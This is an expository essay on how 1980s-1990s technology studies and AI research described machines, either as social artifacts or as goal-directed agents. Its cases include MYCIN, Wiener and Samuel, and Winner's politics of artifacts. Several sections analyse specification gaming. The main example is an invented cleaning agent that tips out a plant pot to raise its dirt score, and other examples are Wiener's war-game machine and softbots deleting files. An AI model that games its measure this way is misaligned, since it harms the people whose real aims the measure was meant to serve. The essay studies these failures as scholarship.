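# AI as a Social Artifact and AI as a Goal-Directed Agent in the Technology Studies of the 1980s and 1990s

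## Two ways to describe the same machine

Technology studies is the historical, sociological and political study of how people make and use technologies. In the 1980s and 1990s, several scholars in the field turned to artificial intelligence (AI). They wrote about AI programs as social artifacts, explaining the programs' form, meaning and effects through the people and institutions that built, described and used them. AI researchers often described the same programs as goal-directed agents, systems that choose actions by how far those actions should advance some aim. This vocabulary went back to the cybernetics of the 1940s.

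Both descriptions can be true of the same machine, but they raise different questions, and someone who uses only one will look for the dangers of AI in only one kind of place. MYCIN, a medical program that a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s, is a convenient case for trying out both because its makers recorded their choices and failures at length in the 754-page *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984).

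### MYCIN as a social artifact

MYCIN advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious bacterial infection. It was an expert system, a program that applies stored specialist knowledge to problems people normally take to an expert. The book's opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, traces it to a few people who happened to be at Stanford together. Edward Shortliffe was a medical student who had just discovered AI in a computer science course. Stanley Cohen, the medical school's chief of clinical pharmacology, was already building a program to warn of drug interactions. Bruce Buchanan had worked on DENDRAL, an earlier program that worked out chemical structures from laboratory data. They applied for their first grant in October 1973. Over the following decade, money for MYCIN and its offshoots came from American health agencies, the National Science Foundation,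 and the research offices of the Defense Department and the Navy.

The Stanford group wanted to change how doctors prescribed antimicrobial drugs. In one study that the chapter reports, a panel of experts reviewed the treatment of 340 patients on these drugs in a community hospital and judged 13 percent of the decisions rational and 66 percent clearly irrational. A computer program was only one possible remedy. Hospitals could also send doctors on courses, or set up a system to monitor and approve their prescriptions. The group first considered a program that would monitor prescriptions and issue warnings. They dropped that plan partly because such a program would already need expert knowledge of antibiotics, and partly because it would have to draw on three separate computers, in the pharmacy and two laboratories. A program that a doctor consulted at a terminal did not need those connections.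 The difficulty of linking three computers therefore helped turn a device for checking on doctors into one that doctors consulted when they chose, which considerably changed who had power over whom.

AI research probably gained more from MYCIN than patients did. Tests of the program's decisions had gone well, but its planned trial on the hospital wards never took place, and the team retired its medical knowledge in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, acknowledges that the project's medical and AI goals competed for resources.

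The doctor typed in the facts of the case and could ignore the advice, but that did not settle doctors' worries. Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* cites a 1970 observation that physicians saw formal decision aids as a threat to their jobs and professional standing. If the advice was wrong and a patient died, the doctor who followed it, the specialist who supplied the faulty rule, or the university might have to answer for the death. The team's main evaluation, published in 1979, listed the legal implications among the questions still open.

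### MYCIN as a system that seeks a goal

*Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe's account of what MYCIN did when it ran, includes none of this history. The program stored its knowledge as about 200 rules (almost 500 by 1978), each linking conditions to a conclusion. Under one rule, if an organism of uncertain identity stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows in air, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1) that it belongs to a certain family of bacteria.

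A separate part of the program, the inference engine, decided which rules to try and when. It used backward chaining, which the MYCIN team also called goal-directed control. It started from what it had to establish and searched for rules that would establish it. Shortliffe calls the single top-level rule the goal rule. Under this rule, if an organism required therapy and the program had considered other possible organisms not yet found in a culture, the program listed the drugs that might work and picked the best. Otherwise it reported that the patient needed no treatment. A whole consultation was one attempt to apply this rule to one patient.

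To apply the goal rule, the program must establish whether any organism requires therapy. Under another rule, an organism requires therapy if it is associated with significant disease, so the program must check whether the organism is significant. A further rule counts an organism as probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule can determine where the sample came from, so the program prints a question to the doctor. It applies the answer to the rules that led to the question, then checks the next condition. If an early condition in a rule fails, the program discards the rule without printing the questions that later conditions would have prompted. Shortliffe retells this search in the first person, as if the program were thinking aloud, and labels the retelling informal.

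Described this way, MYCIN has an aim that anyone can read in its code, and one can ask whether it is the right aim. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1996), in an essay he had drafted by 1983, tried the program on a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines. It recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy remarks that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then, because cholera kills through loss of fluid. He told the story to show that MYCIN did not know its own limits, and he expected any physician to notice the omission. The story also shows that the program's aim differs from the doctor's, since the goal rule is about organisms and the drugs that act on them, while the doctor wants the patient to survive.

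A subtler version of the same problem appears in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), for which Yu, Fagan and colleagues collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases: MYCIN's, those of eight people at Stanford ranging from a medical student to faculty specialists, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing that one came from a program. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65 percent of the time, against an average of 55.5 percent for the five faculty specialists. The result is respectable but limited by the small number of cases, as the team conceded.

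The team also judged the prescriptions by whether the drugs would have acted against the germ that turned out to be responsible. By that measure, MYCIN tied with four others, including the doctors who had treated the patients. Those doctors had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. A program built only to avoid missing a germ could score perfectly by prescribing everything, but it would worsen the overuse of antibiotics that MYCIN's makers had set out to reduce.

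The two descriptions meet in MYCIN's WHY command. A doctor could type WHY in reply to a question, and the program would print the rule that needed the answer and the goal that rule served. It could not explain why anyone should believe the rule, as Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. Any justification was stored in text fields attached to the rule, including one for the author's name, and the inference engine could not use their content. A doctor who wanted to know why the rule was there had to look beyond the program's goals to the people who had written the rule.

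### What AI consisted of

MYCIN was an expert system, a kind of AI program that outsiders were just beginning to notice. Allen Newell, a founder of AI, wrote in his foreword to the MYCIN book that expert systems had transformed the field within seven years, and he pointed to the entrepreneurs who were selling them and to Japan's plans for a "Fifth Generation" of computers. AI researchers, as well as sociologists, had doubts about the field's terminology. Newell noted that "expert system" had begun as a pun, because the program was expert at something and also played the part of the expert one consults. People were already applying the term, he added, to almost anything with pretensions to success. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, went further and blamed the flamboyance of the terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" for some of the unrealistic expectations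 around them.

Planners were a second kind of program. A planner started from descriptions of the present situation and the desired one, along with a list of possible actions, and searched for a sequence of actions that led from one to the other. The standard example is STRIPS, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute wrote around 1970 to direct a robot. There were also conversation programs. The best known was ELIZA, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1966, which picked out key words in a typed sentence and returned the sentence rearranged, often as a question. The vocabulary of goals fits a planner exactly and MYCIN quite well. It does not fit ELIZA, which pursued no goal, though users still confided in it.

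### What technology studies argued against

In 1980 technology studies was hardly a field yet. Historians of technology had had a society and a journal since the late 1950s, and some sociologists of science had begun observing scientists in laboratories. Political theorists and scholars of factory work also wrote about machines, mostly without reading the other groups' work. In 1992 Bijker and Law, in *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, still listed separate literatures that they hoped to bring together, from the economics of research to feminist work on how technologies acquire a gender.

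These scholars did all reject two views. One was that tools are neutral, and that whether they do good or harm depends only on how people use them. Bijker and Law open their book with the Californian earthquake of October 1989, when a two-deck section of the Nimitz Highway in Oakland collapsed on the people driving through it. Its concrete pillars had vertical reinforcing rods but no spiral ones. Engineers knew this and worried about it, but the authorities had postponed the repairs for lack of money, which resulted from political choices about taxes and priorities. Bijker and Law use the case to show that no technology is purely technical. It is equally evidence against neutrality, since none of the drivers had misused the road.

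The other opposing view was technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by a logic of its own, each device following from the last whatever anybody wants, so that society can only adapt. Bijker and Law answer that technologies have no inherent momentum and "might have been otherwise." MYCIN supports their view in a small way. Its designers first considered storing medical facts in a semantic network, a web of linked concepts. They switched to rules, the form that came to define expert systems, because they had trouble building the network and because Cohen and his fellow physician Stanton Axline could follow a chain of rules and criticize it.

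### Six authors

Two of the founding texts predate the 1980s. *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), by Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, is about tasks that people ought not to hand to computers even if computers can do them. *Autonomous Technology* (1977), by the political theorist Langdon Winner, is about what people mean when they say that technology is out of control. Winner published the essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" in 1980.

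Sherry Turkle, who trained in sociology and psychology, spent years among children, hobbyists and AI researchers for *The Second Self* (1984), her study of what computers lead people to think about themselves. The British sociologist Steve Woolgar surveyed what people were saying about AI and expert systems in *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985). He suggested that sociologists might use AI to re-examine their axiom that there is something distinctively social about human behaviour.

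Michel Callon, a sociologist at the École des Mines in Paris, published a study in 1986 of marine biologists, fishermen and scallops in a Breton bay that counted the scallops among the actors. His colleague Bruno Latour, a philosopher by training, wrote about a mechanical door-closer in 1988 under the pen name Jim Johnson. *Social and Epistemological Bases of Technology Transfer* (Vaux, 1999) cites Callon, Latour and John Law for actor-network theory, which traces how people and things together produce an outcome.

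These writers differed in their approaches. Weizenbaum insisted on a deep difference between human beings and computers, Woolgar wanted to study how people draw that line, and Callon and Latour chose a vocabulary that did not presuppose it. Latour and Woolgar had written a book together in 1979, but their approaches later diverged. Vaux reads Latour's 1987 work as a challenge to colleagues who explained technologies by the social groups around them. In 1993, Winner complained that the sociologists traced in detail how technologies came about but said little about how those technologies then affected people.

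A common claim about these authors is that they all placed responsibility for AI with people and that none of them feared a machine's own objectives. The two parts of this claim need separate evidence. A writer could hold MYCIN's makers answerable for a cholera patient's death and still think that the program's goal needed correcting. An author's silence about machine goals also proves little in a text about scallops or a door. The second part would be refuted by a passage in which one of the six traces a danger to a machine's goal, and not only to the people who built the machine or profit from it.

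## What it means for a machine to have an objective

Readers need to know what counts as a machine's goal before they can recognise a passage that traces a danger to one. MYCIN is an easy case, because its programmers wrote down a goal rule that anyone could look up. But people who write about machines use the word "goal" in at least four ways. They may mean the function a designer intends, the set point of a device that corrects its own errors, a goal represented inside a program, or a goal that an observer ascribes to a machine because doing so helps predict what it will do. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a device and still disagree about whether it has a goal. A thermostat and a chess program are enough to show how the four senses differ.

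### Functions and set points

A thermostat's designed function is to keep a room comfortable. A chess program's function is less obvious, because the programmer may want it to win while the company that pays for it wants to sell computers, and a narrow defeat in front of the press might help sales nearly as much as a win. A machine's designed function depends on what people want from it. It doesn't determine how the machine will behave, since a broken thermostat has the same function as a working one.

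In their 1943 essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow tried to define purpose by what a machine does. They counted active behaviour as purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed at some final condition. They denied that every machine qualifies. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands do not move toward any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. They called machines that do qualify, such as a torpedo that steers itself toward its target, intrinsically purposeful. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

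The mechanism they had in mind was negative feedback, in which a device measures the gap between its present state and the goal and uses this error to control what it does next. A household thermostat, which the essay does not mention, works this way. When set to 20 degrees, it turns the heating on if the room is colder than that and off again once the room is warm enough. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. Feedback can also make a machine miss its target. A machine that badly overshoots a moving target receives a stronger correction, overshoots on the other side, and may swing more and more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have a diseased cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings further and further until the water spills.

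A set point can differ from the designed function even when nothing is broken. A thermostat mounted above a radiator will hold the air around its sensor at 20 degrees while people across the room shiver. The temperature at the sensor is the machine objective, meaning the aim or measure that the machine's behaviour serves, whatever its designers wanted.

The feedback account fits a torpedo that follows the sound of a ship, but it fits a chess program badly because a checkmate twenty moves away gives off no signal. The philosopher Richard Taylor raised the general problem in 1950. People search for things that do not exist, such as the Holy Grail, and since no signal from the Grail can guide them, something in the searcher has to represent the goal.

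### Represented and ascribed goals

In a chess program, a way of scoring moves or positions stands in for the goal. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes the simplest kind of game program. Its programmer gives numerical weights to such things as pieces won or lost and how freely the pieces can move. The program uses these weights to score each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. This is a represented goal, which a programmer can find in the code and change. The position of a thermostat's dial might also count as a representation, but a minimal one, because the device never uses it to compare courses of action.

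A program can reach a high score without winning the game. The checkers programs of the time were good enough to beat their programmers, but Wiener noted that they were clumsy at finishing off an opponent. Most used the same strategy throughout, which worked well while the board was full but became less relevant once only a few pieces remained and the program had to manoeuvre them into position.

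Observers can also ascribe goals to a system without looking inside it. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) is the best-known defence of doing this with machines. John McCarthy held that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, and sometimes necessary in order to express what one knows about its state. He considered an ascription legitimate if it gave the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helped someone understand, predict or repair the machine. His thermostat had three possible beliefs (the room is too hot, too cold or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he kept the case for the same reason that mathematicians keep zero as a number even though counting doesn't require it.

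The philosopher John Searle thought this was absurd. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his favourite of the exaggerated claims people have made for computers, and recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy recited the three. Searle objected that a machine does not understand anything merely by running a program. That may be right, but anyone who says the thermostat "believes" the room is too cold still correctly expects the heating to come on.

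Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, approached the question through prediction. *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguishes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. The first works from the physics of its circuits, and the second from its design, assuming that it functions as the programmer intended. Against a good program, both are too slow to be practical, even for the programmer. An opponent does better with the third, which Dennett called the intentional stance. It assumes that the machine is trying to win, knows where the pieces are and will make the most sensible move. He later argued that if this method reliably predicts a system's behaviour, there is no further fact about whether the system really has beliefs and goals. The method also works on a thermostat, but it adds little because a thermostat's behaviour is already easy to predict from its design.

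The goals people ascribe to a program can differ from the goals represented in it. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett reports a chess programmer's complaint that a rival's program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program stated this goal. The habit was a by-product of other things in the code. Someone who only reads the code can therefore miss an aim that matters in play, and a programmer who learns of the aim by watching games may find no statement of it to delete.

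### How a program works toward a goal

Planning programs used represented goals for much more than scoring moves. Their basic method was means-ends analysis, which Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built into their General Problem Solver in the late 1950s. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the action is not yet possible, the program sets a subgoal of making it possible and applies the same method to that subgoal.

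Newell and Simon illustrated this with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, and a car reduces distance. His car will not start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there do not know that he needs one, so he has to telephone them. STRIPS, the robot planner, worked in much the same way. Nobody types in the subgoals, and they can look quite unlike the goal they serve, as when taking a child to school leads to looking for a telephone.

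For these planners a situation either satisfied the goal or did not. That is awkward when outcomes are uncertain, or when some successes are better than others. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that organised the whole field around agents, used a rule from economics and decision theory to deal with such cases. An agent, in the book's terms, is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome if it takes the action, and adds up the results:

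EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here a is an action, s is one of its possible outcomes, P(s | a) is the probability of s given a, and U(s) is the utility of s. EU(a) is the expected utility of a. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

A footnote in the textbook warns people who choose measures of success that they often get what they ask for. If they score a cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean that up too. As an invented example, suppose that a floor has 2 kilograms of dirt on it and that the agent's utility is the number of kilograms in its bag at the end of the day. The agent can leave the floor alone, vacuum it, or tip out a plant pot holding 4 kilograms of soil and then vacuum everything up. The vacuum cleaner sometimes clogs before it has finished, and more dirt makes this more likely.

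| Action | Possible outcomes | Expected dirt in the bag | Expected dirt left on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the floor alone | 2 kg stays on the floor | 0 kg | 2 kg |
| Vacuum | 90%: all 2 kg collected; 10%: clogs with 1 kg left | 1.9 kg | 0.1 kg |
| Tip out the pot, then vacuum | 80%: all 6 kg collected; 20%: clogs with 3 kg left | 5.4 kg | 0.6 kg |

The designer wants as little dirt as possible on the floor, so she would choose plain vacuuming. The agent tips out the pot, because 5.4 is more than 1.9. It has made no mistake in its arithmetic or its predictions. The measure matches the designer's wishes when the only choice is between vacuuming and doing nothing, so she could test the agent in a room without plants and find nothing wrong. Even in a room with a plant, she would come home to a clean floor four times out of five.

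A vacuum cleaner that never clogged would not help, because the agent would score 6 for tipping out the pot and 2 for leaving it alone, and the floor would end up clean either way. With that cleaner, measuring the dirt left on the floor instead would remove the agent's reason to tip out the pot. But the agent would have no reason to avoid the pot if the plant stood in its way, because the designer cares about the plant but has never specified that.

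### Wiener's argument and Samuel's refutation

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician among the three authors of 1943, had been worrying about this since the 1940s. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* recovers an article he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do what we ask and not what we ought to ask. The newspaper never printed it. He set out the case at more length in a lecture of December 1959, which the journal *Science* published the following May. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats the article as the beginning of a new conception of how people and machines relate, at a time when many people feared both automation and nuclear war. The article wanders through chess, Nelson's tactics and fairy tales, but it contains an argument with four premises:

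1. A machine can do things that its designer did not foresee. Wiener's evidence was that a checkers program could learn to beat the person who programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play. It did so by adjusting its own weights to fit the record of games won and lost.
2. A machine can act faster than people can understand what it is doing. They may be able to work out its behaviour eventually, but perhaps only long after it has finished the task. Weizenbaum took up this point in 1976.
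3. People can correct a machine only if they know in time that it needs correcting. Wiener compared an operator without this knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because his body does not report its position to him. An off switch is little use to someone who does not know when to press it.
4. People are liable to give the machine a purpose that differs from what they want. If the rules for winning a war game do not match what a country actually wishes for itself, a machine trained on the game may win on points at the cost of national survival.

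Norbert Wiener concluded that before starting a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire."

The war machine meets all four conditions. Wiener noted that its trainers would have to rely on a game, because enough experience of real nuclear war to train it would probably leave nobody alive. His other industrial example is weaker. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who finds the warehouse full of unsaleable bottles six months after he should have stopped production. The purpose is certainly wrong, but the owner is ruined because nobody checked the warehouse in those six months, and the machine's speed has little to do with it.

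Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September, under the same title with the words "a refutation" added. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his answer. Samuel argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are those of the programmer, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules that the programmer specified. He said that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

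Wiener and Samuel disagree mostly about the first premise. Wiener opened his article by rejecting the very slogan that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put into it. Both men could describe the checkers program correctly in their own terms. Samuel had put in the rules by which the program adjusted its weights, so in one sense he had put in everything. But he had not put in the resulting weights and could not have predicted the moves that beat him, which is all Wiener's argument requires. In this passage, Samuel does not deny that machines are fast, that people may notice trouble too late, or that programmers may specify the wrong thing. His "subsidiary intentions" even describe how the trouble could arise, since tipping out a plant pot would be one, derived from the measure the programmer chose.

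Samuel's point about will does count against another part of Wiener's article, the comparison of machines to slaves. Wiener argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and cited the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters. But a slave can dominate a master because he has wishes of his own, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any. The comparison also adds nothing to the war game example, in which the machine does exactly what its instructions require.

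Two decades later the disagreement had narrowed, although Samuel did not put it that way. In draft comments on Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession." But he approved of what Wiener had written in the early 1950s, that the machine was dangerous as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings," not as an independent will. A badly chosen purpose is one of those shortcomings. Samuel still complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings." One can fully accept this complaint about blame and still want to correct the machine's purpose before switching it on. Russell, the textbook author, later took Wiener's side. According to *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), he returned to Wiener's observations and declared some of AI's fundamental assumptions mistaken.

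### Agents that avoid harm

Most AI researchers of the 1980s and early 1990s worked on getting programs to reach their goals. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington asked what else a program might do while pursuing its goal. Their 1994 paper, *The First Law of Robotics: A Call to Arms*, is named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. It warns that society will reject autonomous agents unless someone finds a credible way to make them safe.

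Weld and Etzioni's own agents were "softbots," programs that carried out requests by issuing commands on a computer system. A softbot asked to bring a disk below 90 percent full might delete files that nobody had backed up. To prevent this, Weld and Etzioni gave the planner a second kind of instruction alongside its goals. A "dont-disturb" instruction names a condition that no step of the plan may make false, for example that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. If a step would break the condition, the planner has to find another step or add one that prevents the damage, such as making the copy first. If it can't, it leaves the goal unachieved. A weaker instruction, "restore," lets the agent disturb something provided that it tries to put it back afterwards, such as by relocking a cupboard it had unlocked to fetch something.

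This would protect the plant in the cleaning example only if someone had thought to list the plant. Weld and Etzioni presented the scheme as a first step and made simplifying assumptions, including that the agent knows the initial situation completely and knows what each of its actions will do. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) objects more broadly that, however many restrictions a designer adds, an inventive goal-maximiser may always find a reading of them that clashes with what people want. That seems too strong for the softbot, which had a fixed stock of commands and could not invent a new meaning for "on tape." The objection applies better to machines that learn, such as those Wiener wrote about.

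Wiener, Russell and Norvig, and Weld and Etzioni all saw a danger in the goal or measure that a machine works from, and none of them had to assume that the machine had a will.

### Suchman's objection to plans

Weld and Etzioni took it for granted that an agent first makes a plan and then carries it out. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had already disputed this as an account of how people act. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) she objected to the assumption, common in AI and cognitive science, that plans produce actions and that understanding someone's behaviour means recovering their plan. She argued that people use plans as resources. Someone about to canoe through rapids may plan to keep left and pass between two large rocks. Once in the water, the canoeist relies on skill to respond to currents that no plan describes in enough detail. The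 plan only needs to put the canoe in a good position for using that skill.

Suchman's evidence came from a photocopier with a computerised help system. Users answered questions about the sort of copies they wanted, and the system inferred a goal from the answers, selected a plan for reaching it and displayed the instructions one after another. Suchman filmed people using the machine for the first time, in pairs so that they would talk to each other about what they were doing. She then set out in parallel columns what the users said and did, what the machine could detect of it, what the machine displayed, and the designers' reason for the display.

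The columns show that the machine could detect a pressed button or an opened cover, but not that users were puzzled or were discussing the wrong part of the copier. Some of the worst confusion arose when the display returned to an earlier instruction. In a job with many pages, this could mean that users should repeat the step for the next page, or that something had gone wrong and they should go back and fix it. A human helper usually repeats an instruction because the first attempt failed, and users sometimes read the display that way when nothing was wrong. At other times they continued for several steps after a mistake without noticing it, because their actions happened to match the input the machine was programmed to accept next.

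Herbert Simon, co-author of the General Problem Solver, and the psychologist Alonso Vera defended the planners in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993). They argued that programs that work with symbols can respond to changing circumstances, and that the programs critics offered as alternatives to planning still used internal representations of the situation, even when they built no plan in advance. Earlier robotics work gives them some support. By 1972 the STRIPS group had added a component that checked the robot's situation as it worked and could skip steps that were no longer needed or repeat ones that had failed.

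So a strong version of Suchman's objection, that planning programs must follow their plans blindly, is wrong. The reply is less effective against the photocopier case, because the help system there also adjusted its instructions to events. It could adjust only to events it could detect, and it could not detect most of the signs a human helper would have used to tell that the users had gone wrong.

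Her objection also does not rule out goals. She opens the book with a contrast, drawn from earlier anthropologists, between European navigators and those from the Pacific islands of Truk. The Europeans chart a course and try to keep to it. The Trukese navigator sets out with a destination and steers by the wind, waves and stars as he finds them. He can point to his destination at any moment, though he may be unable to describe his course.

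## Winner's thesis that artifacts have politics

In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", Langdon Winner claims that artifacts can embody particular forms of power and authority. His examples include road bridges, foundry machines, a tomato harvester and the atom bomb, none of which works toward a goal as a torpedo or a planning program does. The essay appeared in *Modern Technology*, a 1980 issue of *Daedalus* that grew out of a conference Winner and Weizenbaum both attended.

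Winner defined "politics" as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations" and whatever people do within them. By this definition, a factory floor has politics even if nobody there votes. He used "technology" to mean all of modern practical artifice, but to avoid confusion he wrote about particular pieces or systems of hardware.

Winner admitted that the claim sounds wrong at first, because people have politics and things do not, and blaming the hardware can hide the people responsible. The usual advice was to look past the device to the social or economic system around it, a view he called the social determination of technology. He thought it a useful corrective to technological determinism and to studies of "the computer and its social impacts" that leave out how the computer came about. But taken literally, it implies that technical things do not matter at all. On that view,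 once a researcher has found the powerful people behind a machine, there is nothing left to explain, and the machine is no different from any other instrument of power, such as a tax. Winner wanted explanations to include the properties of the machine as well as the people behind it.

Winner described two kinds of cases. In the first, a device's design settles an issue in a community, and a different design could have settled it differently. In the second, a technology requires a certain kind of political relationship, or is at least strongly compatible with it, and redesigning the technology or replacing the people in charge makes no significant difference.

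### Designs that settle an issue

The best-known example is a set of about two hundred overpasses on Long Island, outside New York City. Robert Moses, who controlled much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s to the 1970s, built them over his parkways, the landscaped roads that led to the island's parks. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for twelve-foot buses. Winner took the motive, class bias and racial prejudice, from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. White people with cars could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park, but poor and Black people, who normally used public transport, could not take a bus along the parkways. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. Winner stressed that Moses's structures went on shaping the city after his political alliances fell apart.

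The foundry machines come from Cyrus McCormick II's reaper factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s McCormick spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines, which were new and largely untested. They made worse castings than the old process and cost more to run, so they make no sense as an investment in efficiency. But McCormick was fighting the moulders' union, whose local organisers were skilled workers, and unskilled men could operate the new machines. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

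Winner used both cases to argue against the idea that tools are neutral. Moses's bridges carried cars and McCormick's machines cast metal, and both had political effects without anyone misusing them. Those effects came from decisions people made about the design and arrangement of the equipment before anyone used it.

Both stories involve people who meant harm, and Winner called the stories almost conspiratorial. His next example was the buses, buildings and pavements that kept many disabled Americans out of public life. He attributed this exclusion mostly to neglect. He then discussed the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California had been developing since the late 1940s. It cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and collects it in a single pass, whereas pickers used to go through a field three or four times. The shaking bruised ordinary tomatoes, so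 plant breeders produced hardier but less tasty ones.

According to the Daedalus essay, the machine cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each one cost more than $50,000. If the saving does not already account for that price, a grower saving six dollars a ton would have to harvest over 8,000 tons to recover it. Small growers could not spread the cost over enough tomatoes. The number of growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose substantially, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner does not compare tomatoes with a crop still picked by hand, so it is unclear how many growers would have left the business anyway.

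Winner located the politics of this case in a process that had run for decades. Public agricultural colleges tended to do research that suited large businesses, the businesses profited from the results, and the profits and the research reinforced each other. He compared the result to a stacked deck, from which some interests were bound to receive a better hand. He thought it neither correct nor insightful to say of such cases that someone had intended harm. As far as he knew, nobody had argued that this one was a plot, and William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, expressly cleared the developers of wanting to concentrate the industry.

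Much of this happens through the choice of what to measure. An engineer who judges a harvester by its cost per ton will correctly call it a success, but that measure leaves out the number of farms and pickers, just as the cleaning agent's measure left out the plant. Winner favored a political remedy. Farmworkers and their allies were already suing the University of California for spending tax money on such machines, and he thought people should examine new technologies as carefully as they examine laws. He wanted them to do so early, because people have the most choice when they first introduce a technology and less once they have committed money and equipment to it and formed habits around it.

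### Technologies that require a kind of authority

In all the cases so far, one can imagine a similar device with quite different effects. Winner found the other class of technologies more troubling, because choosing one of them means choosing a form of political life.

Winner took his main statement of the idea from Friedrich Engels, who in 1872 argued against anarchists that a revolution could not abolish authority. Even if workers owned the cotton mills, the steam engine would still fix their hours, and somebody would have to coordinate the stages of spinning. Engels thought the same of railways and ships at sea. Winner noted that Marx had written nearly the opposite in *Capital*, where he argued that modern machinery makes the old hierarchical division of labour obsolete.

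Arguments of this type vary in two respects, and Winner complained that writers often left it unclear which version they meant. First, a technology may require a social arrangement or only fit well with one. By "require" Winner meant practical necessity, as a car requires wheels. Second, the arrangement may lie inside the technical system, like discipline in Engels's mills, or outside it, in society at large. Advocates of solar power usually made the weaker claim about society at large, that small, scattered collectors suit a democracy.

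Winner's clearest case is the atom bomb. As long as it exists, its destructive power requires a rigid chain of command, closed to anything that might make its use unpredictable. This is true in democracies and dictatorships alike, whatever the character of the rulers. Winner conceded that the bomb is special. For railways and refineries, he cited the historian Alfred Chandler, who had documented the large managerial hierarchies that came with such systems, but he did not think this proved that the systems needed them. Other writers pointed to car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-run plants in Yugoslavia as alternatives. Whether a hierarchy is necessary depends partly on which losses of efficiency people will accept, and Winner observed that people often end the discussion with "that's no way to run a railroad" before anyone has weighed those losses.

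His plutonium example shows how a requirement inside a technical system can spread to the society around it. If power companies recycle plutonium as reactor fuel, there is more of it for terrorists or criminals to steal. Guarding against theft could mean background checks, informers and wiretaps, first for workers in the industry and then for other citizens. The legal scholar Russell Ayres had written that if someone did steal some, the case for "literally turning the country upside down" to recover it would be overwhelming. In Winner's account, each measure is a reasonable response to the properties of plutonium, given the decision to use it, even though no official wants a police state.

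Winner must have believed that some dangers do not come from bad designers or bad institutions. New managers of the bomb or of plutonium would face the same pressures as the old ones, and the only sure way to avoid the harm is to do without them. But none of the dangers in the 1980 essay, including these two, comes from a technology's own aims.

### The dispute over the bridges

The bridges fill only three paragraphs of the essay, as James Sumner pointed out in a discussion among historians of computing that included Berry (2015), but they are what most people remember. In *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, the German sociologist Joerges (1999) found 151 citations of Winner's piece in a journal index and traced how the story changed as it was retold. In one German article, Moses had become an architect, his parkways were the only way to the beaches, and Winner himself had noticed the low bridges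 and grown suspicious.

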